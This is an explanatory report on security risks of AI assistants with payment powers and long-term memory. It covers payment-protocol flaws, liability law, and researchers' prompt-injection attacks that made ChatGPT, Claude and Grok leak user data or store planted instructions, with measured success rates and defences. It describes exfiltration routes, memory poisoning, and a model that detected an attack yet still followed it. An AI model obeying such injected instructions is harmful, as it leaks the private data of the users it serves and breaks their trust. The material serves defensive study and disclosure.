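The search produced 40 problems that the team could not find in earlier work, ten of them in AP2 and five in ACP. One AP2 problem concerned the list of permitted merchants. If a merchant's unique identifier was empty, Google's software compared names and web addresses, so it accepted a different merchant with the same name and web address. The documentation marks the identifier as required, but its short examples of merchant lists leave it out. In ACP, the record of a successful cardholder check did not have to state which order the check was for.

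Jiang and colleagues caution that these are not demonstrated flaws in live services. Their results for x402, a protocol that builds payment into web requests, give some indication of how such findings apply to real software. They reproduced all 13 new x402 findings in software from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, but only five in two other implementations, which had extra checks or lacked the relevant feature. They did not make the same comparison for the AP2 and ACP findings. The team reported everything to the maintainers, and several issues were still under investigation or repair when the paper appeared.

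According to its documentation, AP2 "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the signed conditions to limit the damage, so an agent that is tricked by a bad shoe shop can still spend only $200, and only at a shop on the list. This design is sensible and works well when the conditions are narrow, but it works much less well in the camera case, where the manipulation changed the conditions themselves.

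The cap also depends partly on the agent's software. To prevent several purchases under one mandate, AP2 forbids the shopping agent from signing a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but they don't have to. The documentation suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each order before signing, so that the language model wouldn't make the decision.

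### What memory adds

An attacker who knows nothing about the architect has to guess what she normally pays for. Her assistant may have notes that she pays a builder in stages, about $4,000 at a time, towards the end of the month. An attacker who steers the assistant can use those notes to choose an amount and date that wouldn't surprise her, and she is more likely to approve a familiar request without reading it closely.

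An attacker who learns from the assistant's memory what a user's normal payments look like must still change something to profit, most obviously the account that receives the money. The bank can compare that account with its own records, which the assistant's memory can't alter, and many European banks also check whether the payee's name matches the account. Memory therefore probably does more to help an attacker deceive the person who approves a payment than to get past the bank's software. If the bank or card network enforced a list of permitted payees, it would stop the attacker even if the amount looked right.

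Memory also affects payments when nobody is attacking. The assistant drafts the conditions of an open mandate and may base them on what it remembers about the user's budget and favourite shops. If the memory is wrong or out of date, the conditions will be too, and the mistake will become part of the mandate when she signs it. She may well mistake a plausible figure on the screen for one she chose herself.

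None of this has a good measurement behind it yet. Aviv and colleagues included memory in their risk scores, but as a judgement and not an experiment. They averaged a standard severity score with the sum of ten factors specific to agents, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplied the result by 0.97. Memory use is one of the ten factors. For manipulation before signing, the severity was 8.3 and the factors came to 6.5, with memory rated 0.5:

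$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 7.2$$

High risk starts at 7.0. The same sum gives 6.9, which is medium, for an assistant with no memory, and 7.4 for one that relies on memory fully. Memory makes a small difference to the score, but enough to raise this threat from medium to high. The weights are a convention, so the score is a poor guide to how much money memory would help anyone steal.

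### Who bears the loss

The new schemes provide evidence of who agreed to what, but they leave it to others to decide who pays. AP2's stated aim is to help card networks work out who is responsible, but its specification leaves open how disputes are handled. Payment law determines who pays, and legislators wrote it with cards, passwords and human thieves in mind.

The law is clearest when a thief breaks into the assistant's account and pays himself. The payment is then normally unauthorised, and the customer's share of the loss is small:

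| Payment | Customer's usual maximum loss | When it can be higher |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | $50 | If the user of the card had real or apparent authority |
| US debit card or electronic transfer | $50 | Up to $500 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code late; no fixed limit on some later losses if she ignores a statement for 60 days |
| UK | £35 | If she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
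| EU | €50 | If she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |

It is much less clear who bears the loss when the assistant had permission to pay but a stranger's text misled it. Regulation E, which governs debit cards and electronic transfers in the United States, doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or code to the person who made it. The official commentary makes her fully liable even if that person exceeded his authority, until she tells the bank to stop accepting his payments. For example, she is liable if she lends her nephew a card for groceries and he buys a television. An assistant isn't a person under the regulation, but the company that runs it is, because the definition includes organisations. A bank could argue that the customer gave that company access and must bear the loss.

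The customer could point to another part of the commentary, which treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or code by fraud. But in a prompt injection the attacker may never obtain either. He gets the assistant to use them for him, and the regulation's wording doesn't clearly cover that. For credit cards, authorisation depends partly on whether the assistant had actual, implied or apparent authority, which is largely a matter of state law. Under both sets of rules, it also matters whether the customer received a benefit, so a buyer who keeps the wrong shoes has a weaker case than one whose money went to a stranger.

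Under British and EU rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she denies authorising it, the bank has the burden of proof, and a record that someone used her card or login is not necessarily enough. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence than most banks have now, but the bank would still have to show that her consent to its general conditions covered the disputed purchase, and she would have to explain why she approved those conditions.

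Another rule in both places suits open mandates well. If a customer agreed to a payment through the seller, such as a card payment, without knowing the exact amount, she can claim a refund within eight weeks if it was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending. A $900 charge under a vague permission might qualify, but a $199 charge under a $200 cap almost certainly wouldn't. A thief who used the assistant's memory to keep to her usual amounts would make this refund harder to get.

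Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme excludes card payments, and its rules describe a customer who was deceived, so it is uncertain whether they protect a customer whose assistant was deceived while acting for her. In November 2025 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on new payment rules that would extend refunds to people fooled by someone posing as their bank, but these rules also describe the deception of a person.

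An assistant can also buy the wrong size without any attacker being involved. American law recognises contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it acts for, so the buyer will usually be bound and will depend on the shop's returns policy. She might also seek compensation from the company behind the assistant. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not mistaken payments. A claim against the company would have to rest on national law or on its contract with her, which the company wrote.

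## Theft of memories through prompt injection

Spending limits don't protect the information the architect's assistant has stored about her. Even an assistant with no card on file and no access to her email can leak her history if it reads a stranger's web page and can then contact the stranger's server. Researchers have made ChatGPT and Claude do this, and Grok do something similar, often while the user was asking for something ordinary, such as a summary.

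### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists what has to come together before such a theft is possible. Simon Willison is a programmer and one of the people who coined the term prompt injection. His "lethal trifecta" consists of:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker may control
- some way of sending data out

An assistant can send private data out just by opening a web page, because the address it requests can contain the data and the server records that address. If the assistant has no way to send data out, a hostile page may still cause it to give a wrong answer, but the private data stays where it is.

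Memory changes the first condition. Let $D$, $U$ and $C$ stand for private data, untrusted text and a channel out, and let $T$ be an opportunity for theft. In the notation used earlier for logins,

$$T \Leftarrow D \wedge U \wedge C$$

Before assistants had memory, $D$ was false unless the user typed or attached something private in that chat. An assistant with memory starts every chat with private data, so $D$ is always true and the rule shortens to $T \Leftarrow U \wedge C$. If the architect asks for a summary of an article about roof insulation, the model can also access unrelated memories about her clients and her sister's wedding while it processes the article.

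The second condition would matter less if models could reliably ignore instructions in the material they read, but a stranger's page reaches them in the same form as the user's request. Database engineers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately. Developers of assistants can label the page as untrusted and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the label is only more text, and training only makes the model more likely to ignore them. Ordinary code doesn't enforce this behavior, so the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next.

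Filters that inspect incoming text have a related problem, because they must often recognise a lie without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people play on office staff. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like routine business correspondence and worked in half of OpenAI's tests of a particular request. A forged email asking for a file to be sent to the accountant may have the same wording as a genuine one.

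Models have become much harder to fool. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in the summer of 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models working as coding agents, with automatic checks on their actions. That is an impressive result, but the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If the scenarios are the independent units, zero successes in 72 is compatible at the usual 95% level with a true rate of up to about 4%:

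$$1 - 0.05^{1/72} \approx 0.04$$

An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a 1% success rate, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, which is why Willison calls 99% protection a failing grade in security. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, and Anthropic's test did not cover the everyday chat product with its memory. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a 2026 Claude model that detected the attack but still followed the attacker's instructions.

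### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

The oldest of the five main attacks no longer works, but the later ones repeat much of it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text from an untrusted source could make ChatGPT's macOS app leak everything the user typed and every reply, including in later chats. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that the leak continued because the instruction had been planted in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had introduced a check on links and images at the end of 2023, but the app could still send data out by loading images.

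OpenAI first closed Rehberger's report as a matter of "safety" rather than security, according to TechSpot. After he reported the problem again with a working demonstration, OpenAI issued a partial fix. According to Candid.Technology, the September 2024 patch blocked the use of images to send data out. Websites and documents could still cause ChatGPT to save things to memory.

A year later, in November 2025, the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which described seven weaknesses and techniques that could expose users' memories and chat history. By then OpenAI had added a second layer of protection. According to the report, ChatGPT used a separate model to read web pages. A hostile page could mislead that model, but the model could not leak the user's memories because it had no access to them.

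The isolation failed because the separate model's answer went back into the main conversation. ChatGPT, which did have the memories, then processed that answer as part of its own earlier output and could follow instructions in it. The link check also failed, because it trusted a well-known website whose links could forward a visitor somewhere else. Tenable did most of its research on the older GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. It worked with OpenAI to fix some of the weaknesses, but expected that prompt injection itself would probably not be fixed systematically in the near future.

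The third case began on 26 September 2025, before Tenable published, when the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT that could expose the user's memories, chat history, and data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two safeguards that failed. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses to stop it from adding private data to them, but Radware found a way to get data out using only unaltered addresses. OpenAI had also tried to keep memory and connected services separate within a chat, but the separation was incomplete.

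OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. The company that ran OpenAI's reporting programme had reproduced the attack within four days, so most of the delay came afterwards. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it directly.

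OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that records addresses already on the public web and has no access to anyone's conversations. An address the crawler has seen is unlikely to contain the architect's secrets, since it existed independently of her chats. If the crawler hasn't seen the address, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may carry information from the conversation. This is a better test than a list of reputable sites, because Tenable exploited that kind of trust. OpenAI adds that the rule guards only against quiet leaks through the address itself and doesn't make the page trustworthy.

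The warning is the weaker half of this defense. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that at one point asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. That is a low baseline, though a warning about a link may well do better because people see it less often than an agent's constant requests for approval.

### Claude's address rule

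Paul's July 2026 test is the most relevant of the five to identity, because he took a short list of facts about a person. He used the ordinary Claude website, with no connected apps, experimental settings or ability to run code. The attack required only Claude's memory and its standard tool for reading web pages.

Anthropic had anticipated the danger. Claude could open an address only if it met one of three conditions:

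1. The user had typed it in the conversation.
2. Claude's web search had returned it.
3. A page that Claude had already opened linked to it.

Ordinary code enforced this rule, so no argument could persuade the model to break it. When Paul asked Claude to open an address with his name in it, the request failed. The design stopped the simplest form of theft every time, and Willison (2026) writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that it had impressed him.

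The gap was in the third condition. The first depends on the user and the second on a search engine, but the third depends on whoever wrote the page, and Paul had written it. Using only links that the rule permitted, he got Claude to reveal his full name, employer and home town to a server he controlled, without anything in the conversation looking wrong.

Claude's training was a second safeguard. Simple instructions worked unreliably, and he tried several pretexts that were too contrived before finding one that Claude accepted. But an attacker only has to find a working pretext once, and can then use the same page on every visitor until Anthropic notices.

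Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying its staff had already identified the problem. It then removed the third condition, so the tool no longer follows links on the pages it opens. Willison described the hole as closed on 15 July, six days after Paul's post. A major advantage of the repair is that it doesn't require Claude to recognise a malicious page. The change presumably makes Claude a little less useful, since users who want it to read the next page of a long article may have to paste in the address.

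Anthropic's prior knowledge of the gap suggests that the company tests its own product competently. It also means that two parties had found the gap separately while it was open, and a third could have done so without telling anyone. Willison doesn't say in his account how long Anthropic had known.

Paul's boldest claim is that Claude sent out the answers to his security questions. His server logged three items: his name, his employer and his home town. Most professionals publish the first two themselves. Only the home town is a common answer to a security question, and even that is a slightly imperfect match, because services tend to ask for the city of birth and many people grew up somewhere else. Paul did not try to log in anywhere with what he had taken.

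If the stolen home town is also the customer's city of birth, an impostor should be able to answer that security question about as often as the real customer. Google's old figures suggest he would seldom be able to answer a second question about the father's middle name. Few large websites accept such answers, so the home town would be useful mainly on the phone. This kind of theft also gives the attacker no login and no permission to act. It therefore supports the part of the argument that depends on what an assistant knows, but has no bearing on the part about what an assistant is authorized to do.

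The claim is stronger if it is about the channel. Paul had found a way to send out arbitrary text, and the three facts were only examples. Claude could search his whole conversation history, so a patient attacker might also have obtained his father's middle name, if Paul had ever mentioned it. A user who had pasted a mortgage application into a chat would have had much more to lose than Paul did.

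In another Claude case, Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* found that an attacker could build a profile of the user from history and memory alone, with nothing connected to the assistant. A weakness in Anthropic's own website had made a hostile link look trustworthy. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data* reports that Anthropic told Oasis it had fixed the injection flaw.

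### Grok

On 20 August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that when a user asked Grok to summarise a web page prepared for the attack, Grok sent out the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in that conversation. Grok did not ask for confirmation or show a warning.

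Adversa AI's headline refers to "chat histories", but the demonstration covered the current conversation, and none of the items had to come from long-term memory. It is therefore weaker evidence about stored memories than the other four cases. The attack could still expose sensitive information that a user had just shared with Grok, such as a medical problem.

Filters could not read the hostile instructions in the form they arrived in. Once Grok had processed them, nothing recorded that they came from an outside page, and nothing limited where Grok could then send data. The same attack did not work on Gemini because Gemini's code-running tool can't reach outside websites, as one of the researchers said in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026). Google had removed the third condition from that tool, so it mattered less whether the model obeyed.

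xAI's response was the poorest of the five. Adversa AI reported the problem on 3 June and received an acknowledgement with no date for a fix. It wrote again on 4 and 10 August without getting an answer, and the attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the first report. Adversa AI sells software that it presents as a defence against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about its broader warnings, though hardly about whether the demonstration worked.

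Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares the industry's fixes to putting up a barrier on a dangerous bend instead of rebuilding the road. Willison's 2025 list supports the comparison. It has 14 earlier cases from April 2023 to February 2025, including one involving Grok, and vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Researchers then look for another route. Anthropic's removal of link-following and OpenAI's public index are stronger than most fixes because they restrict whole classes of address. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode is more restrictive still.

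### How much of a memory an attacker can take

The five cases show that theft was possible, but a demonstration with three facts is weak evidence of how much of a memory would eventually leak. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaks to a different kind of attacker, the developer of a malicious tool that a user has connected to an agent.

Companies keep each user's memory separate, so that one customer can't query another's. Gao and colleagues point out that this doesn't control what the agent passes to a tool. An agent booking a medical appointment, for instance, may include remembered health conditions in the request. Their attack exploited this behavior to extract memories systematically. They filled a test memory with 200 records, mainly from a public collection of medical conversations, and counted how many the tool's owner obtained.

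| Use of the malicious tool | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| 20 times, with other questions in the same chats | 47.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| Once, then 200 routine questions in new chats | 76.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

The best of the older methods that the team adapted got 30.0% in the first test with GPT-5-mini. In the last row, a single use of the tool exposed more information than twenty uses did, because a planted memory restarted the theft during the later questions. This gave the attacker many more opportunities than the one visible use suggests.

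Retrieving more memories for each question, which a designer might do to make an assistant better informed, also made the leak worse. The share rose from about 60% when the agent fetched two records at a time to 90.5% when it fetched six.

Two common defences helped but did not solve the problem. Instructing the model not to transmit private data reduced the share from 80.0% to 32.5%, and screening the tool's replies with a second model reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend limiting which records each tool may receive and enforcing those limits outside the model.

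These were laboratory agents with data taken from other sources. The team also tested two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, using its own test records, with results between 29.5% and 67.5%. The paper describes most of these results as above 50%, but only three of the six are. The theft was often noticeable. In the first test with GPT-5-mini, users got a proper answer only 61.5% of the time, and someone whose agent fails that often may disconnect the new tool. The team did not measure how many records would help an impostor, which matters because a conversation about a rash, for example, contains few answers to security questions.

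Some tools require authorisation through OAuth, and the tool's owner can use the resulting token to identify the user. Stolen records are then linked to a name, so an impostor does not have to work out whose they are.

### What an assistant gives away by its choices

An outsider may learn part of an assistant's memory without any injection. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) considers someone who deals with the assistant legitimately, such as a supplier or a colleague, and sends it only ordinary requests. If the architect's assistant keeps proposing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the supplier can guess that she is a vegetarian. The evidence is stronger if the assistant makes the same kind of choice in a different task.

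The researchers automated this reasoning and scored its conclusions against what the memory contained. Their score combines precision $P$, the share of conclusions that were right, with recall $R$, the share of stored facts that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With up to 16 follow-up requests, the method scored 0.619 out of 1 across four sets of test tasks and three memory systems, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because several of the existing attacks look for stored text and the test gave them none to find. A fairer comparison held the number of requests roughly constant. Requests chosen based on earlier answers scored 0.651 on a smaller balanced sample, and a fixed series scored 0.281.

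The team then tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with invented users and at most three requests each. The method scored 0.500, against 0.180 for the next best. The test used only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had stored each one, so the result doesn't mean an outsider would learn half of everything a user had ever said.

This leak is hard to stop because it comes from personalisation working properly. With two defences that screened each reply, recovery after 16 follow-ups was still about 65% and 90% of the undefended level. A third defence, which withheld choices that memory had influenced, reduced the average score to 0.187 but made the assistant worse at its job. In an experiment cited by Li, Xiao and colleagues, summarising users' histories cut the word-for-word leakage of planted test strings by 64% to 76%, but a supplier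 can still learn about a user from the assistant's choices without seeing the words.

The recovered facts were mostly tastes and routines, such as an interest in travel photography or scenic bike rides. Like the wishes and worries that ChatGPT saves, they are of little use for passing an identity check, though a dietary habit may hint at a religion or an illness. The result is weaker evidence for the argument about identity than Paul's three facts.

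### Attacks on real victims

All five named cases are demonstrations by researchers, who used their own accounts or prepared examples and reported the flaws to the vendors. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the Grok work as a controlled proof of concept, not a confirmed mass breach.

There is little evidence about criminals' use of these attacks. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT mostly try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. These are real attempts, but OpenAI doesn't distinguish researchers from thieves, name victims or give numbers. In eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, a Radware executive asserts that attackers are already exploiting companies' limited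 ability to see what their agents do, but he identifies no incident, and Radware sells security products. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars through such attacks, although he expected something expensive to happen eventually.

There may be few known victims because such thefts are rare. Criminals can buy leaked personal data in bulk, which is easier than getting a particular person's assistant to read a particular page, and vendors have closed most of the published routes. But a theft like Paul's would also be very hard for its victim to discover. The conversation looks normal, and if someone later gives her home town to a phone company, she has no way of tracing it back to Claude. The companies that run the assistants are better placed to find out, because they could search their logs for requests that used a route before they closed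 it. They could then publish the number of accounts affected.

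## Hostile entries planted in memory

A web page can steal from an assistant's memory only while the assistant is processing the page, unless it also leaves an instruction in the memory, as in Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT. In security terms, stealing memories is a loss of secrecy. A planted memory may leak nothing at first, but it is already a loss of integrity because the store contains something the user didn't put there.

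A planted entry can lead to theft weeks later. Suppose the architect asks her assistant in March to go through her unread email, and a stranger's message causes it to save a note about what to do when she mentions tax. She deletes the message. In April she asks for help with her tax return and types in her income. The software retrieves the note because it concerns tax, and the model follows it and sends the stranger a copy of her question. Two of the three conditions for theft arose at different times, the untrusted text in March and the private data in April.

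The stranger therefore gets information she had not yet given the assistant when the attack began. Keeping identity numbers out of memory doesn't prevent this, because the attack takes them from the conversation in which she types them.

### Why stored entries get more trust

An email reaches the model as the output of a tool, and developers train models and build filters to treat such output with suspicion. But Piet and colleagues explain that software typically adds retrieved memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, which models are trained to trust strongly. A stranger's sentence that gets into memory moves from the text the model should trust least to the text it trusts most. Filters on incoming email don't catch the sentence when it is retrieved, because it now comes from memory.

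The entry also tends to lose any record of where it came from, because assistants often reduce what they process to short notes about "the user". A stranger's claim can then look just like the user's own remark. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which tested six classes of attack on two agents, reports that agents retrieve entries without checking their origin. The attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and more often against agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively.

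In a June account of how it protects Copilot's memory, Microsoft (2026) points out that a planted entry takes effect after the original context is gone, when the user is less likely to notice it and it is harder to investigate.

Researchers at the networking company Cisco used a hostile software package to overwrite the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, on a test machine. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt and treated the new text as authoritative. When the researchers asked where to keep an API key (a secret that one program uses to log in to another), Claude Code recommended a source file that would become part of the project's permanent history, and gave no warning. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco considers a significant improvement.

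Anthropic did not accept responsibility for the whole problem. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, and therefore any program running as that user, and that users must check the packages they install. This is reasonable, because a hostile package can do a lot of damage without Claude's help. The case is better evidence of how much authority Claude's memory had than of a new way to break into a computer.

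### One hostile email and a hundred harmless sessions

*Trojan Hippo*, from May 2026, provides the fullest measurement of attacks that plant a hostile entry in memory and later use it to steal data. Piet and colleagues built a simulated email assistant that could search an inbox and send, answer and forward messages. The attacker could only send it an email. In each test, the assistant processed the hostile email, went through up to 100 harmless sessions, and then received a message from its user about something sensitive. The attack succeeded if that message reached the attacker.

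The sensitive topics were finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity. A typical identity message contained a driving licence number and the last four digits of a Social Security number. A program wrote the hostile emails and improved them by trial and error, separately for each topic and kind of memory. The researchers then tested the best ones on conversations the program had not used. They assumed that the attacker knew how the assistant was built.

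These are the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence:

| Kind of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails made for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts with a separate model | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in a long context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

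Without memory, the rates were 5%, 0% and 0%, so memory accounts for nearly all of the risk here. The GPT-5 column probably understates what an attacker could do, because the researchers couldn't afford to optimise emails against that model.

Each percentage comes from only 20 cases, four per topic, so a single case moves it by five points. A result of 17 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%, and the real uncertainty is wider because the four cases in a topic shared one hostile email. The order of the harmless sessions also affected the results. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for the long context, the attack always succeeded in 14 of the shuffles and succeeded much less often in the other six.

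The lack of a steady decline over 100 sessions is more informative than the exact percentages. A user could have gone weeks without seeing anything odd.

On the identity topic, the attack succeeded in 12 of 16 cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8 of 16 with GPT-5-mini. Gemini leaked the identity message every time with three kinds of memory and never with Mem0. The attack collects part of a Social Security number, which some services may still accept as proof of identity over the phone.

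### Four defences and their costs

To work, a planted instruction must be saved to memory, be retrieved in the right session and make the assistant send a message. Piet and colleagues tested two defences that keep the instruction from being saved, one that makes it harder to retrieve intact, and one that blocks the message. They also measured how much the defences impaired seven everyday tasks, such as recalling a preference or answering an email. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with search over past conversations.

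| Defence | Attack success | Average success on the seven tasks | Example of what suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Store only the user's own words | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier suggestions: 95% to 25% |
| Save nothing after opening the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from a session that involved email: 100% to 0% |
| Limit each stored piece to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Replying with details from earlier chats: 100% to 70% |
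| Information-flow control | 0% | 71% | Answering an email: 100% to 0% |

The length limit was the weakest defence, since a short enough instruction still fits. When the memory was a list of saved facts, the limit left Gemini's figure unchanged at 85%. Storing only the user's words doesn't work for such a list either, because the model writes the entries itself, and a stranger's text can influence what it writes.

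An average can hide the complete loss of one task, so the researchers also calculated the harmonic mean. If $u_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, then

$$\text{HM} = \frac{7}{\frac{1}{u_1} + \frac{1}{u_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{u_7}}$$

When memory held only the user's words, six tasks stayed at 100% and one fell to 25%, so the harmonic mean was $7/(6 + 4) = 70\%$. The harmonic mean is zero when any task fails completely, as happened with both defences that averaged 71%. Such a defence may still suit someone who never needs the failed task. The researchers found that saving nothing after opening the inbox was the best compromise for a user who mostly wants recall, and that storing only the user's words was best for someone who uses the assistant heavily for email. They guessed how often each kind of user performs each task because no public data exist.

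Information-flow control works like a contamination rule. Each session starts clean, and it becomes tainted when the assistant opens the inbox or recalls a note from a tainted session. Every note carries the label of the session that produced it. Ordinary code, outside the model, then refuses to send any message from a tainted session. If $t$ is 1 for anything tainted and 0 for anything clean, the rule for a session $s$ and a note $m$ is

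$$s \text{ recalls } m \;\Rightarrow\; t(s) \ge t(m), \qquad s \text{ sends a message} \;\Rightarrow\; t(s) = 0$$

A note planted by email has $t(m) = 1$, because the assistant had the inbox open when it saved the note. Any session that recalls the note is therefore tainted and cannot send anything. This holds even if the stranger's text completely fools the model, which is why the attack failed in every test.

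The same rule also blocks legitimate requests. If the architect asks her assistant to open her sister's email and answer that Saturday is fine, opening the email taints the session, and the code blocks the reply. The label records only that text came from the inbox, so the code can't distinguish her sister from a stranger, and the architect has to send the reply herself. The rule may block more legitimate tasks than the table shows. Another task also involved opening an email and replying to it, and the researchers expected it to fail under this policy, but they recorded no loss.

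The 0% also applies only to theft. If a planted note contains a false phone number, the assistant can still show that number to the user in a tainted session, because showing an answer on the screen doesn't send a message to anyone.

### How often models store and use false entries

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a wider range of planted entries, including many that were not meant to steal anything. They placed 700 target entries in documents such as news articles, court records and patents. Of these, 500 were beliefs or facts about the user, and 200 were supposed preferences that would later lead an agent to do something harmful. The chance that an entry has its effect is a product of three rates:

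$$\Pr(\text{effect}) = \Pr(\text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{recalled} \mid \text{stored}) \times \Pr(\text{used} \mid \text{recalled})$$

The middle rate was 90% to 98% when the later conversation was on a related subject. The other two varied much more between models:

| Model | Beliefs and facts: stored | Used once recalled | Agent instructions: stored | Used once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
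| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude resisted mainly at the first stage. Once an agent instruction was in its memory and came up in a related task, Claude still acted on it 60% of the time. When the team ran all three stages together, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. In unrelated ones it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

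The number of entries a model stored depended heavily on the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Using a separate program to write memories also helped somewhat, because in this study that program received the user's question and the assistant's answer but never the document. With this program, GPT-5.5 stored 75% of the beliefs and facts, and Claude stored 14%. Some of these set-ups relied on leaked or reconstructed copies of the companies' instructions, so they may differ from the real products.

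The team therefore also tried some attacks by hand on the live websites. The attacks planted the intended entry in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that real products were vulnerable, but they are a poor measure of how often an attack would work, because the team had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

Telling the model not to save anything from documents was an unreliable defence. With a simple warning, Gemini stored none of the beliefs and facts, while GPT-5.4 stored 97% of them. With a warning that software had refined over many attempts, every model stored about 6% or less. When the team adapted the attack to that warning, Kimi's rate rose again to 65%.

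### Claude's rules for writing to memory

Claude's reluctance to store instructions may come partly from Anthropic's rules. In April 2026 Embrace The Red published the guide Claude then had for its memory tool. The guide barred Claude from storing verbatim commands or sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, passwords and card numbers, and required it to check for conflicts with existing entries. Rehberger wondered whether Anthropic had added the rule about commands in response to earlier research, including his own on ChatGPT.

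An assistant that doesn't save passwords, identity numbers or commands leaves less in its memory for a thief to take and makes it harder for a stranger to plant instructions there. Rehberger found that instructions were harder to plant than facts, which is consistent with the gap between 64.2% and 6.5% in Pulipaka and colleagues' results.

False facts remain a problem, because they are neither secrets nor commands. Rehberger used a hostile image to make Claude Opus 4.7 save that its user was Neo, a 43-year-old NASA astronaut who liked ice cream and cookies. The attack worked in five of ten attempts. He had opened a new account, so the check for conflicts had no real name or job to compare with the false ones. A user with a year of history might have been better protected.

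The rules are also only text that the model is supposed to follow, whereas code limits which web addresses Claude can open. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as a safety issue and encouraged him to send it to another address, where he got no reply. His test predates Claude's topic files, and he has not reported whether the attack works on them.

### When the memory is already full

A newer test, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), measured what happens to a planted entry in a memory that already holds a long history. One example is an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference might also forward every later invoice.

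One study compared five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Each run exposed the agent to one hostile text, then gave it ordinary tasks. With attacks refined for each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% of later tasks with Graphiti and 46% with Letta. Graphiti often stored the hostile text in full but failed to return it in searches, which protected the user.

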